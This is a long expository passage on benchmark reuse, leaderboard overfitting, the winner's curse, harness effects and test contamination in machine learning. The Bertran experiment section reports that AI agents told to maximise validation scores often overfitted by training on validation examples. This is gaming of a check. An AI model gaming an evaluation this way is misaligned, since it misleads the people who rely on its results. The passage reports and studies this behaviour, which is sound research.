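Developers tested thousands of models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle's larger contests, and the rankings stayed mostly sound. The worst-case formula √(k/n) allowed errors of tens of points. Researchers have proposed explanations based on how developers use scores, how alike their models are, how many answers a test allows, and what happens to a method after publication. These explanations are compatible, and each has some evidence.

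### Reacting only to clear improvements

The majority-vote attack needs the score of every submission, but a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. Blum and Hardt based the Ladder on this difference. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step, such as one percentage point, and starts with a record worse than any possible error rate.
2. A developer submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its error rate on the test set.
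3. If the error is below the record by more than the step, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and announces it as the new record.
4. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the old record, so the developer learns only that the model was not clearly better.

This stops a hill climber who changes one label at a time. On 10,000 test examples, a correct change lowers her error by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the step, so she never finds out which changes helped.

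The proof counts what a developer could learn. With a step of η, the record can fall only about 1/η times, or 100 times for a one-point step. Anyone who knows when the record changed, and to what, knows everything the algorithm revealed. The logarithm of the number of possible histories is therefore roughly (1/η) · log(k/η), however the developer chose her k models. With that number of histories in place of k, the formula for models fixed in advance gives an error of about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), and the step itself adds up to η. A smaller step reveals more about the test set, while a larger one hides more of the progress. At the best compromise, the error in the announced record is of the order

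(log(kn)/n)^⅓

With 10,000 test examples and 1,000 models, the Ladder's error bound is 11.7 points, ignoring constants, compared with 31.6 points when exact scores are reported. With a million models, the Ladder's bound rises only to 13.2 points. The limit of about n² queries doesn't apply to the Ladder because it isn't designed to give an accurate score for every model.

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt added random noise to each comparison and each announced record. With this change, the error shrinks as n^−0.4 instead of n^−⅓, which lowers it to 9.5 points in the first example. He also proved that any further improvement would yield a better method for estimating every model's accuracy, a harder problem on which progress had stalled.

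A guarantee accurate to about ten points is of little use to people who compare tenths of a point, so Blum and Hardt also proposed a practical version that announces a record only when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new model and the record holder. When they ran it on the real submissions to the Kaggle photograph contest, only a few of the top ten changed places. This version also resisted the majority-vote attack. Among 1,000 coin-toss lists, only about seven on average beat all the earlier ones, so a leaderboard that announces only records hides more than 99% of the scores the attack uses.

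Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Publication habits partly fit this description, since researchers report record scores and leave most failures unpublished. But researchers see their exact scores, and in grad student descent they follow up changes that help only a little. Many researchers also track their own best scores separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one contestant holds M accounts, the Ladder's guarantee requires about M times as many test examples. Thirty laboratories that share what they learn might weaken the guarantee in the same way.

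In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how much developers gain from seeing exact scores. The developers were AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, which wrote training code for eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some agents saw the full validation score of each model they trained. Others learned only whether each model beat their previous best, and they did as well or slightly better on unseen data. Useful changes were apparently large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. With at most 50 queries and seven improvements, the answers up to the seventh improvement can form about 14 million possible sequences. For 5,000 validation examples, that guarantees an error of at most 4.7 points.

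This experiment shows that developers can make progress with very little feedback, but human researchers may still use the extra information when they have it.

### When many models can be best

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria, such as mathematics, coding and translation, that users can weight as they like.

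Three models submitted in turn might have error rates of 10% and 90% on two tasks, 40% on both, and 90% and 10%. The second is better than the first if the tasks count equally, and the third is best for someone who cares only about the second task. All three therefore qualify for the leaderboard, and the developer gets feedback on each. The number of successive models that can each be clearly best under some weighting grows exponentially with the number of criteria. In one simulation, 36 criteria were enough for 4,096 submissions in a row to each be best under some weighting.

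Allouah and Duchi prove how many test examples this requires. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of criteria, the number grows as log k, as it does with one score. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the requirement grows as √k, the same rate as for estimating every model's accuracy. The √k rate holds even if the leaderboard names only the winner under each weighting and gives no scores. But it depends on users mixing the criteria freely. If they compare models on one task at a time, the requirement reaches that rate only when the number of tasks is of order k.

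They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. For each, they chose two real models with complementary weaknesses and built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one model or the other at random. The attacker submitted these routers, used the feedback to pick the promising ones, and combined those by majority vote into a final router. Under one form of feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. Under the other, it showed only new records in the overall score. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back from the attacker.

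| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | False winners, task scores shown | False winners, overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |

The averages are 95% and 49%. No final router came first on the held-back questions in any trial. On HELM Lite, the attacker saw task scores for about 13,000 of nearly 33,000 routers, but rarely saw a new overall record. Requiring a clear margin reduced false winners under both forms of feedback. On HELM Capabilities, with a margin of half a point, they fell to 66.8% with task scores and 8.4% with overall records.

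The second column of percentages is also a reason to be cautious about single scores. LiveBench had only 204 reused questions and the attacker made 2,048 submissions, so a router could probably outscore the real models by luck alone. Revealing only record scores doesn't protect a test set that small.

Ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work runs into the problem. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons led to which later models, then testing those models on fresh questions. Until someone does this, Allouah and Duchi's result mainly limits what one can infer from the past. The reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle comes from contests with one main score, but companies now announce language models with long lists of scores.

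### Models that make the same mistakes

Real image classifiers tend to get the same images right and wrong, unlike lists of answers generated by coin tosses. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. On average they agreed on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have agreed on only 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

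Agreement makes comparisons more reliable because images on which two models agree don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 76% and 75% and take the same test of 10,000 images. Let d be the share of images that only one of them gets right, and Δ the true difference in accuracy. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √((d − Δ²)/n), which gives:

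| Agreement | Images only one model gets right | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the weaker model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (independent mistakes) | 3,700 | 0.61 points | 5% |
| 85% | 1,500 | 0.39 points | 0.5% |
| 97.5% | 250 | 0.16 points | almost none |

Similarity also reduces the advantage of trying many models, since a test set that happens to be easy for one is easy for the others too. If 1,000 models each had a true accuracy of 75.6%, the average of the 66, and made independent mistakes on a test set of 50,000 images, the highest score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. If every pair instead agreed on 85% of images, the highest score would be about 0.4 points too high, the same as for the best of only about 30 independent models.

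Mania and colleagues wanted a guarantee that every score would be accurate, which is harder to get. The standard formula allows 257,397 models, all fixed in advance, if all their scores are to be within one point of the truth with 95% probability. Taking the 85% agreement into account raises the limit about fourfold, to roughly a million. Also assuming that all models get certain easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest raises it to about 100 million. Real models don't quite fit that assumption, but Mania and colleagues suspect that the difference makes overfitting even harder.

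These figures don't cover developers who use earlier scores to choose later models. Covering them requires counting every model they might have built if the scores had been different. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity still helps if those possible models fall into few enough groups, but they did not measure this for real researchers. They also examined an automatic search that picks network designs for CIFAR-10 by their scores. Its 20 highest-scoring designs agreed on 97.6% of images, which raised the number of testable models twelvefold, but this calculation also assumes that the models were fixed in advance.

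High similarity between models doesn't stop a deliberate attack. In Allouah and Duchi's HELM Capabilities experiment, the two underlying models' scores differed by about 0.15 points per question, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two routers that each pick one of these models at random for every question make different picks about half the time, so their scores differ by about 0.08 points per question, equivalent to agreeing on 92% of questions. The attack still produced a false winner in 93% of trials when the task scores were visible.

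### Tests with many possible answers

A wrong guess reveals the right answer when a test has two classes, but on ImageNet it rules out only one class in 1,000. Scores from random guessing also vary less when there are more classes. On 50,000 images, their standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points with two classes and 0.014 with 1,000, so an attacker has much smaller differences to exploit.

Feldman and colleagues prove that k queries to a test set of n examples and m classes can raise a score by at most about √(k/(mn)) without prior knowledge of the labels, compared with √(k/n) for two classes. Their efficient attack gains only about √(k/n)/m, and they suspect that no attack of its type does much better.

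The full protection applies only up to about n/m queries, which is 50 for ImageNet. Beyond that, the proof allows a gain of roughly k/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The only attack in the paper that comes near this rate generally needs an impractical amount of computation.

A developer with a good model also knows a lot about the labels, so Feldman and colleagues suggest treating n as the number of hard images and m as the number of plausible labels for each. Giving the attacker a good model's scores for all 1,000 classes helped only slightly. Focusing on the images where the model was least confident helped more, but less than choosing between the model's two highest-scoring labels, which gained about 3 points.

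Having many classes may help explain ImageNet's durability, but it explains much less about MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten each. Fregonara and colleagues found more inflation on language tasks with two possible answers than on CIFAR-10, although those tasks also had far fewer test examples. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that one collection of hyperparameter searches overfitted most on classification tasks scored by accuracy, and treats this as consistent with the many-class theory. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of classes. For language models, a four-option multiple-choice question is close to the two-class case, whereas an attacker has little hope of guessing a working computer program.

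### Dropping methods that fail elsewhere

Suppose a laboratory publishes a trick that raises ImageNet scores only because it suits ImageNet's test images. Other researchers try it on their own data, see no gain and stop using it. Later models then mainly use methods that worked on several datasets, so overfitting doesn't build up from one generation to the next.

The ImageNot experiment by Salaudeen and Hardt fits this account, because the architectures the field kept ranked in the same order on very different data. But it doesn't show that researchers rejected other designs for failing elsewhere, since those designs may have scored badly on ImageNet too.

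Researchers do not always drop methods whose gains fail to hold up. In metric learning, it took a study by Musgrave and colleagues to show that the methods of 2019 were hardly better than those of 2006.

Bertran and colleagues came closest to testing this question experimentally. They had one agent search for a good model, then summarised its method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent received the summary and the training data, but not the first agent's code or the validation set. It came within 5% of the first agent's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Without a summary, it only matched the first agent's opening attempt.

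Agents then got direct access to the validation examples, with instructions to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on unseen data. When fresh agents tried to reproduce the results from 128-token summaries of the methods, they failed on all 38 of these overfitted results but on only 6 of the other 64.

Short descriptions also limit overfitting in theory, because there are relatively few of them. But the formal limit is loose. With descriptions of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, it allows the validation score to be off by about 20 points, so the successful reproductions are better evidence than the formula.

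The experiment supports only part of the explanation. The agents that overfitted often did so by training on validation examples, which is cruder than favouring a design that happens to score well. The fresh agents also worked on the same dataset, so the results don't show whether a method would fail on another benchmark, or whether researchers would then abandon it. A direct test would be to follow published methods for several years and check whether those that helped on only one benchmark fell out of use sooner. Researchers also copy code and trained weights, which can carry far more information about a test set than a short description can.

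### Checking whether a reused test set is likely to hold up

These explanations all assume that developers learn about the test examples only through scores. They suggest the following checks:

- Developers choose models by one overall score and disregard small gains. A leaderboard that lets users weight many tasks needs a much larger test set.
- Competing models mostly get the same examples right. An organiser who keeps each model's answers can measure this directly, and should trust close rankings less when the models disagree often.
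- Evaluators know what the models were trained on, and it did not include the test examples. Neither the Ladder nor similarity between models protects against a model that has already seen the answers.
- The number of queries is limited for the size of the test set, counting those whose results nobody publishes. CIFAR-10 did not meet this condition and its rankings survived, so a large number of queries is probably most dangerous when the test set is small or another condition fails. Unlimited private testing makes the number impossible for outsiders to check.

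## Luck and unequal tuning in record scores

The top score on a benchmark is probably too high even when nobody has overfitted to the test set. Suppose the test set is hidden, no model has trained on it, and every developer submits one finished model before seeing any scores. Luck will still usually account for part of the top score. The tendency of the highest of many noisy scores to overstate the winner's true ability is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value.

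### Ten equally good models

Ten models that would each solve 75% of an unlimited supply of programming tasks can still score differently on a benchmark of 500. The standard deviation of one model's score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points. If the models succeed and fail independently, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above 75%, and the second highest 1.00. The winner therefore averages about 78.0% and the runner-up about 76.9%, a lead of about one point even though the models are equally good.

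Pairs of ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared agreed on 85% of tasks on average. If every pair of models in this example agreed that often, the winner's score would be 1.9 points too high instead of 3.0, and its lead over the runner-up would be 0.7 points. With independent models but a larger benchmark of 10,000 tasks, the winner's score would be only 0.7 points too high.

The winner's curse nearly disappears when one model is much better than the others. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) consider two independent models tested on 500 tasks. If their true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5%, the winning score is about 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. If the rates are 50% and 60%, the average overstatement is less than 0.01 points.

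### How much luck is in the SWE-bench Verified record

Xu and colleagues applied this reasoning to the February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests. Each of the leaderboard's 173 entries combined a language model with software that lets it read and edit a project's code. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and the third scored 78.8%, a difference of two tasks.

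Nobody knows the entries' true abilities, so Xu and colleagues estimated the luck by resampling. They treated the 500 tasks as if they were the whole population and drew smaller benchmarks from them:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's result on each one.
2. Score and rank all 173 entries on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner of this draw and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones. The difference is luck.
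4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck has less influence on 500 tasks than on 268.

The usual version of this method, the bootstrap, draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. But the observed scores already contain some luck, so with full-sized draws, lucky gaps between equal entries would partly count as real. Smaller draws are noisier, which makes those gaps matter less. Each drawn task includes the results of all 173 entries, so the method doesn't require models to fail independently.

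The two leaders' scores are overstated by an estimated 0.9 points, which gives them a corrected score of 78.3%. They took first place in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry took it in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading tier because sixth place is a plausible rank for all of them. They count a rank as plausible if it falls within a range covering 80% of the draws, which is a fairly lenient standard. With a 95% range, the tier grows to 24 entries.

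The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population. This is doubtful here because all 500 come from only 12 software projects, and a model that handles one project well may gain on dozens of tasks at once. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption by resampling in two other ways, one that kept the mix of projects roughly fixed and one that let tasks from the same project move together. These gave corrections of 1.20 and 1.16 points, compared with 1.12 for ordinary resampling in the same check. The assumption seems to matter little for this benchmark, though some other benchmarks were more sensitive to it. Since the 1.12 differs from the main estimate of 0.9, the correction can only be given as about one point.

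They also tested the correction on 14 benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored the winners on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than those on the full leaderboards because halving a benchmark makes luck about 1.4 times as large.

### What a new record is worth

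The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. The median gain was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven gains were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead exceeds the overstatement.

That rule is rough because the previous record also contained luck, so the two overstatements partly cancel. The noise in the difference between two entries is a more direct guide. Its standard deviation is 1.7 points if the entries agree on 85% of the tasks, and still 1.0 points if they agree on 95%. A gain of 0.8 points is therefore weak evidence that the new entry is better than the old one.

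The median gain was 0.8 points, so at least seven of the 13 gains were at least that large, and the record rose by at least 5.6 points over the year. Luck of about one point can't account for that total, and mostly affects who gets the credit for each step.

Results from the other benchmarks varied widely. Some of them were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected top score | Entries in leading tier |
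|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The corrections ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on LiveBench, and seven of the 14 exceeded one point. On 12 benchmarks, the leading tier had more than one entry. The smallest corrections may not reflect any luck. In the example of two models with success rates of 50% and 60%, the method subtracted 0.18 points on average, over 20 times the real overstatement.

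Organisers can reduce the curse by adding tasks, but halving it takes about four times as many. SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,000 tasks to cut the curse from 0.9 points to 0.45, and about 40,000 to cut it to 0.1. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't reduce it, because the luck comes from which tasks the organiser happened to choose. Xu and colleagues took each entry's recorded answers as given, but running the same model again could produce different answers, which adds another source of luck. Their correction also doesn't cover training on the test tasks, or developers who test many private variants and publish only the best.

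Luck of this kind does less harm to the field's search than it might seem. Picking the luckiest of ten equal models loses nothing, because the others are just as good. With the two models at 50.0% and 50.5%, choosing by score loses 0.2 points of true ability on average compared with always choosing the better one. Ranking errors are likely mainly when models are close in ability, and then a wrong choice loses little. Luck is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the winning score itself, for instance to decide whether a model is reliable enough for a job.

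### Better tuning mistaken for a better design

A model can also win because its developers tuned it more. Suppose two architectures are equally good, and their true accuracy under different hyperparameter settings varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The new architecture's inventors try 100 settings for it, and the best is on average 5.0 points above the typical setting. They try five for the old one, and the best is on average 2.3 points above the typical setting. The new architecture then appears 2.7 points better.

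Unlike a lucky score, this lead would survive on a fresh test set, because the tuned model really is more accurate. But it is a mistake to credit the architecture, because a design *a* in the notation of the outer loop includes both the architecture and its settings, and the comparison changed both. Researchers who adopt the new architecture may gain nothing they couldn't have gained by tuning the old one.

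Several re-evaluations from the late 2010s found this pattern. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom used the same automatic search to retune several designs for predicting the next word of a text. The LSTM, a design from 1997, beat newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it and set new records on two standard collections of text. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network. With enough tuning and enough restarts from different random weights, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. Musgrave and colleagues later found much the same when they compared metric learning methods from 2006 and 2019.

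*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers for such problems, across fields including computer vision, language processing and recommender systems. The failures reported in the surveys included unfair comparisons with older methods.

These studies don't show how often unequal tuning creates a false advance. Researchers are more likely to re-examine a subfield when they already distrust its results, so the published cases probably exaggerate the problem. The ImageNot experiment is evidence against such false advances, but only for milestone architectures. Unequal tuning more plausibly explains small differences between methods that appeared at about the same time.

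### The same model at 70% and 100%

With today's language models, developers keep working after training on the software around the model. This software, often called a harness, determines what the model remembers between steps and which tools it can use. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading entries and one that scored 76.8% all used Claude 4.5 Opus, with different software and in some cases different reasoning settings. The 2.4-point gap between the leading entries and the lower one is small enough to be partly luck, but the differences on ARC-AGI-3 are far too large for luck to explain.

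ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

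ARC Prize defines both setups in its testing policy. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The choice of setup affects the ranking as well as the scores:

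| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize's results table doesn't label the setup behind Claude's 97.7%, but it is probably the adapted one, because the table's figures for the other two models match their adapted scores. If so, OpenAI's model leads on the adapted setup and Anthropic's leads on the standard one.

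Which setup is fairer depends on what the score is used for. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores*, from July 2026, argues that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available and run that way in its products, so a harness that discards the reasoning handicaps them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* replies in effect that a sufficiently general system should manage with its own notes, and that only a shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison. The adapted score is more useful to a customer who will use the model in OpenAI's products, while the standard score is more useful for comparing how well models decide what to remember.

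Comparing scores across setups can mislead. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July 2026. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard harness, a gain of about 55 points if that harness had not changed since July. GPT-6 Astra's adapted score in September was 99.9%, which makes the gain look like 92 points. The model had improved enormously, but the setup accounted for a large part of the apparent gain.

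Unequal setups and luck can also raise the same score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. The harness raised GPT-5.6's score on the benchmark's public games from 13% to 95% without changing any weights. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Keeping the better result can never lower the total, so some of the improvement may be luck, though surely a small part of the 82 points.

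The 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra was the best of six results, one for each reasoning setting. The other five ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%, and the most intensive setting did not score highest. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run instead of an average, so it is unclear from these figures whether the top-scoring setting was better or just luckier.

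## Language models tested on fresh questions

On CIFAR-10, the test images could influence a model mainly when a developer saw a score and changed the design. Test questions can also influence a language model through its training data, because developers train it on web text that may include benchmark questions and their answers. Information about a test can then enter the model's weights even if nobody has scored a model on that test.

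Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in training data. Developers can look for it in their own data. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. But a team that builds on somebody else's model can check only the data it adds. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) points out that most models have no public figures on the overlap, and that outsiders cannot measure it directly without the training data.

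Outsiders can still make new test questions using a benchmark's original method and see whether scores fall, as researchers did for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### GSM1k, a copy of GSM8K with new problems

GSM8K, OpenAI's collection of school arithmetic problems, was one of the most prominent language-model benchmarks between 2022 and 2024. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe a replacement test set called GSM1k. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on it. They made it as follows:

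1. A paid writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a given number of arithmetic steps, and wrote a new problem with the same number. Writers could not use language models.
2. Reviewers checked the problem, and a second person solved it without seeing the intended solution. If the two answers differed, the problem was out. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived.
3. A final audit left 1,375. Zhang and colleagues then dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models find big numbers harder.

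That left 1,205 problems. To check the match, the researchers showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one new, and offered a reward for spotting the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones. With so few people, this second check could easily miss a 10% difference in difficulty. The models' results are better evidence that the two sets are similarly difficult, since many models, strong and weak, scored about the same on both. If the new problems had been much harder, all the models should have done worse on them.

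The five models that lost most were (falls calculated before rounding):

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Command | 44.7% | 38.3% | 6.5 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |

The final version of the paper gives the largest fall as 8 points, but people still quote the 13 points from an earlier version.

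These five falls have standard errors of 1.6 to 2.0 points, and the largest of many noisy falls is probably an overestimate, for the same reason that a record score is. The pattern within model families is harder to attribute to chance. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever its size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker form of this pattern. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing, and several Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

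Even the models whose scores fell sharply could do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small falls in score among the strongest models. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Another, simpler reason is that a model that can solve 95% of fresh problems can gain at most five points from having memorized the test.

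### Familiarity with the test text

If contamination caused the falls, the models that lost most should also be the most familiar with GSM8K's wording. Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity by the probability a model gives to the text of the test problems. A language model predicts text piece by piece, and the measure is

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th piece of the text and c is the number of characters. A model that has read a problem before will usually find each next piece less surprising.

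Models more familiar with the original questions did tend to lose more accuracy on the fresh ones, but the correlation is weak. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared rank correlation, while the body gives it as the correlation itself. The body's version fits better with the paper's Kendall correlation of 0.29, and would mean that familiarity explains only about 13% of the variation in rank.

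Familiarity with GSM8K did not always predict a drop on GSM1k. Llemma, a family of mathematics models with published training data, was very familiar with GSM8K, and its developers had found a few of the test problems in that data. It still scored almost as well on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd scored seven points lower on GSM1k, although it was not especially familiar with GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded reasoning steps suited to GSM8K without including the problems themselves. They also suggest that some developers gathered training data resembling the benchmark, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Choosing by score is ordinary adaptive overfitting, and a lower score on GSM1k could come from either that or contamination.

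### Altered problems and new competitions

GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in the same year, is a similar experiment, but it tests how models handle GSM8K problems when the names and numbers change. The researchers used templates to make the new versions. The newsletter Import AI (2024) reports that small open models such as Mistral-7b did far worse on these than on GSM8K, while the scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini changed much less. A variant that added irrelevant remarks to the problems produced the same pattern.

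A drop on GSM-Symbolic might mean that a model had memorised the original wording, or that it handles awkward numbers badly, which would be a weakness even if it had never seen GSM8K. A model that had memorised the method for each original problem could still do well on the altered versions. GSM1k avoids this difficulty because all its problems are new. GSM-Symbolic is more useful for testing whether a model's arithmetic is robust.

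Both studies are now dated. Zhang and colleagues tested their models between April and July 2024 and promised to release the GSM1k problems by June 2025. Once released, the problems could no longer serve as fresh questions.

The AIME, an American mathematics competition that the most widely advertised benchmark of 2025 drew on, is an obvious source of fresh questions for newer models, but each year's set has only 30. If a model would solve 80% of such questions in the long run, its score on one set has a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and the difference between its scores on two years' sets has a standard deviation of 10.3 points. A fall as large as the worst one on GSM1k would be hard to distinguish from chance. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, since no one matches them as Zhang and colleagues matched GSM1k. A new competition therefore guards against memorised answers on the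 day it takes place, but comparing scores on it with scores on last year's is a poor way to measure how much memorisation had raised the earlier ones.

### Practice on the same kind of task

Testing on fresh questions also fails to detect a legitimate form of preparation. A pupil who works through a hundred past papers will do better on this year's exam without having seen it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call the equivalent for language models "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It includes adding question-and-answer material to the training data and choosing the mix of training text based on how well small trial models score on benchmarks.

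They studied 56 base models, which are language models before any tuning for conversation, on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C the amount of computation used in training, c the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It came to over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

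Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before the test. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less, and θ shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also gave the extra training to only some of the older models, which opened a gap like the one between old and new models. They then closed that gap by giving every model the training.

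Changing the format of the questions gives the clearest evidence. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists four labelled options and the model picks one. In a cloze test, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Both formats require the same knowledge. ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze format.

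| Benchmark | Format | Newer models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | over 7 points |
| MMLU | Cloze | small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Cloze | small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Multiple choice | about as large as on MMLU |

Newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come mostly from skill at multiple choice. They lost their lead in the cloze format, and they gained a lead on ARC when only the layout changed. Neither should have happened if they had simply memorised MMLU.

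The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because practising on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the habits of one benchmark. If newer models had learned more mathematics from better training text, the extra practice could have erased that real advantage too. It didn't erase every difference, since scores still rose with the amount of computation, but the result doesn't separate exam technique from skill. A customer may want a model that has practised arithmetic, but has little use for one that is good at picking letters on multiple-choice questions. The 7 points on MMLU therefore look more like inflation than the 19 on GSM8K do.

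Giving every model the same practice also changed the rankings, which had held up well for image classifiers. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places. A random reshuffle would move each model about 19 places on average, so the original rankings still contained a good deal of information. Before the practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia families at equal computation, but afterwards none of the three stood out.

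Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't want to forbid such practice. They compare it with altitude training, which runners took up around the 1968 Mexico City Olympics. The organisers never banned it, and everyone came to use it. Giving every model the same preparation is expensive, though, and many tasks lack enough suitable training material.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) get around the shortage by letting a model practise on the benchmark itself, with the answer to only one question. The first stage of reinforcement learning uses that question, mainly to teach the format. In the second stage, the model attempts each remaining question many times and is rewarded for attempts that match its own most common answer.

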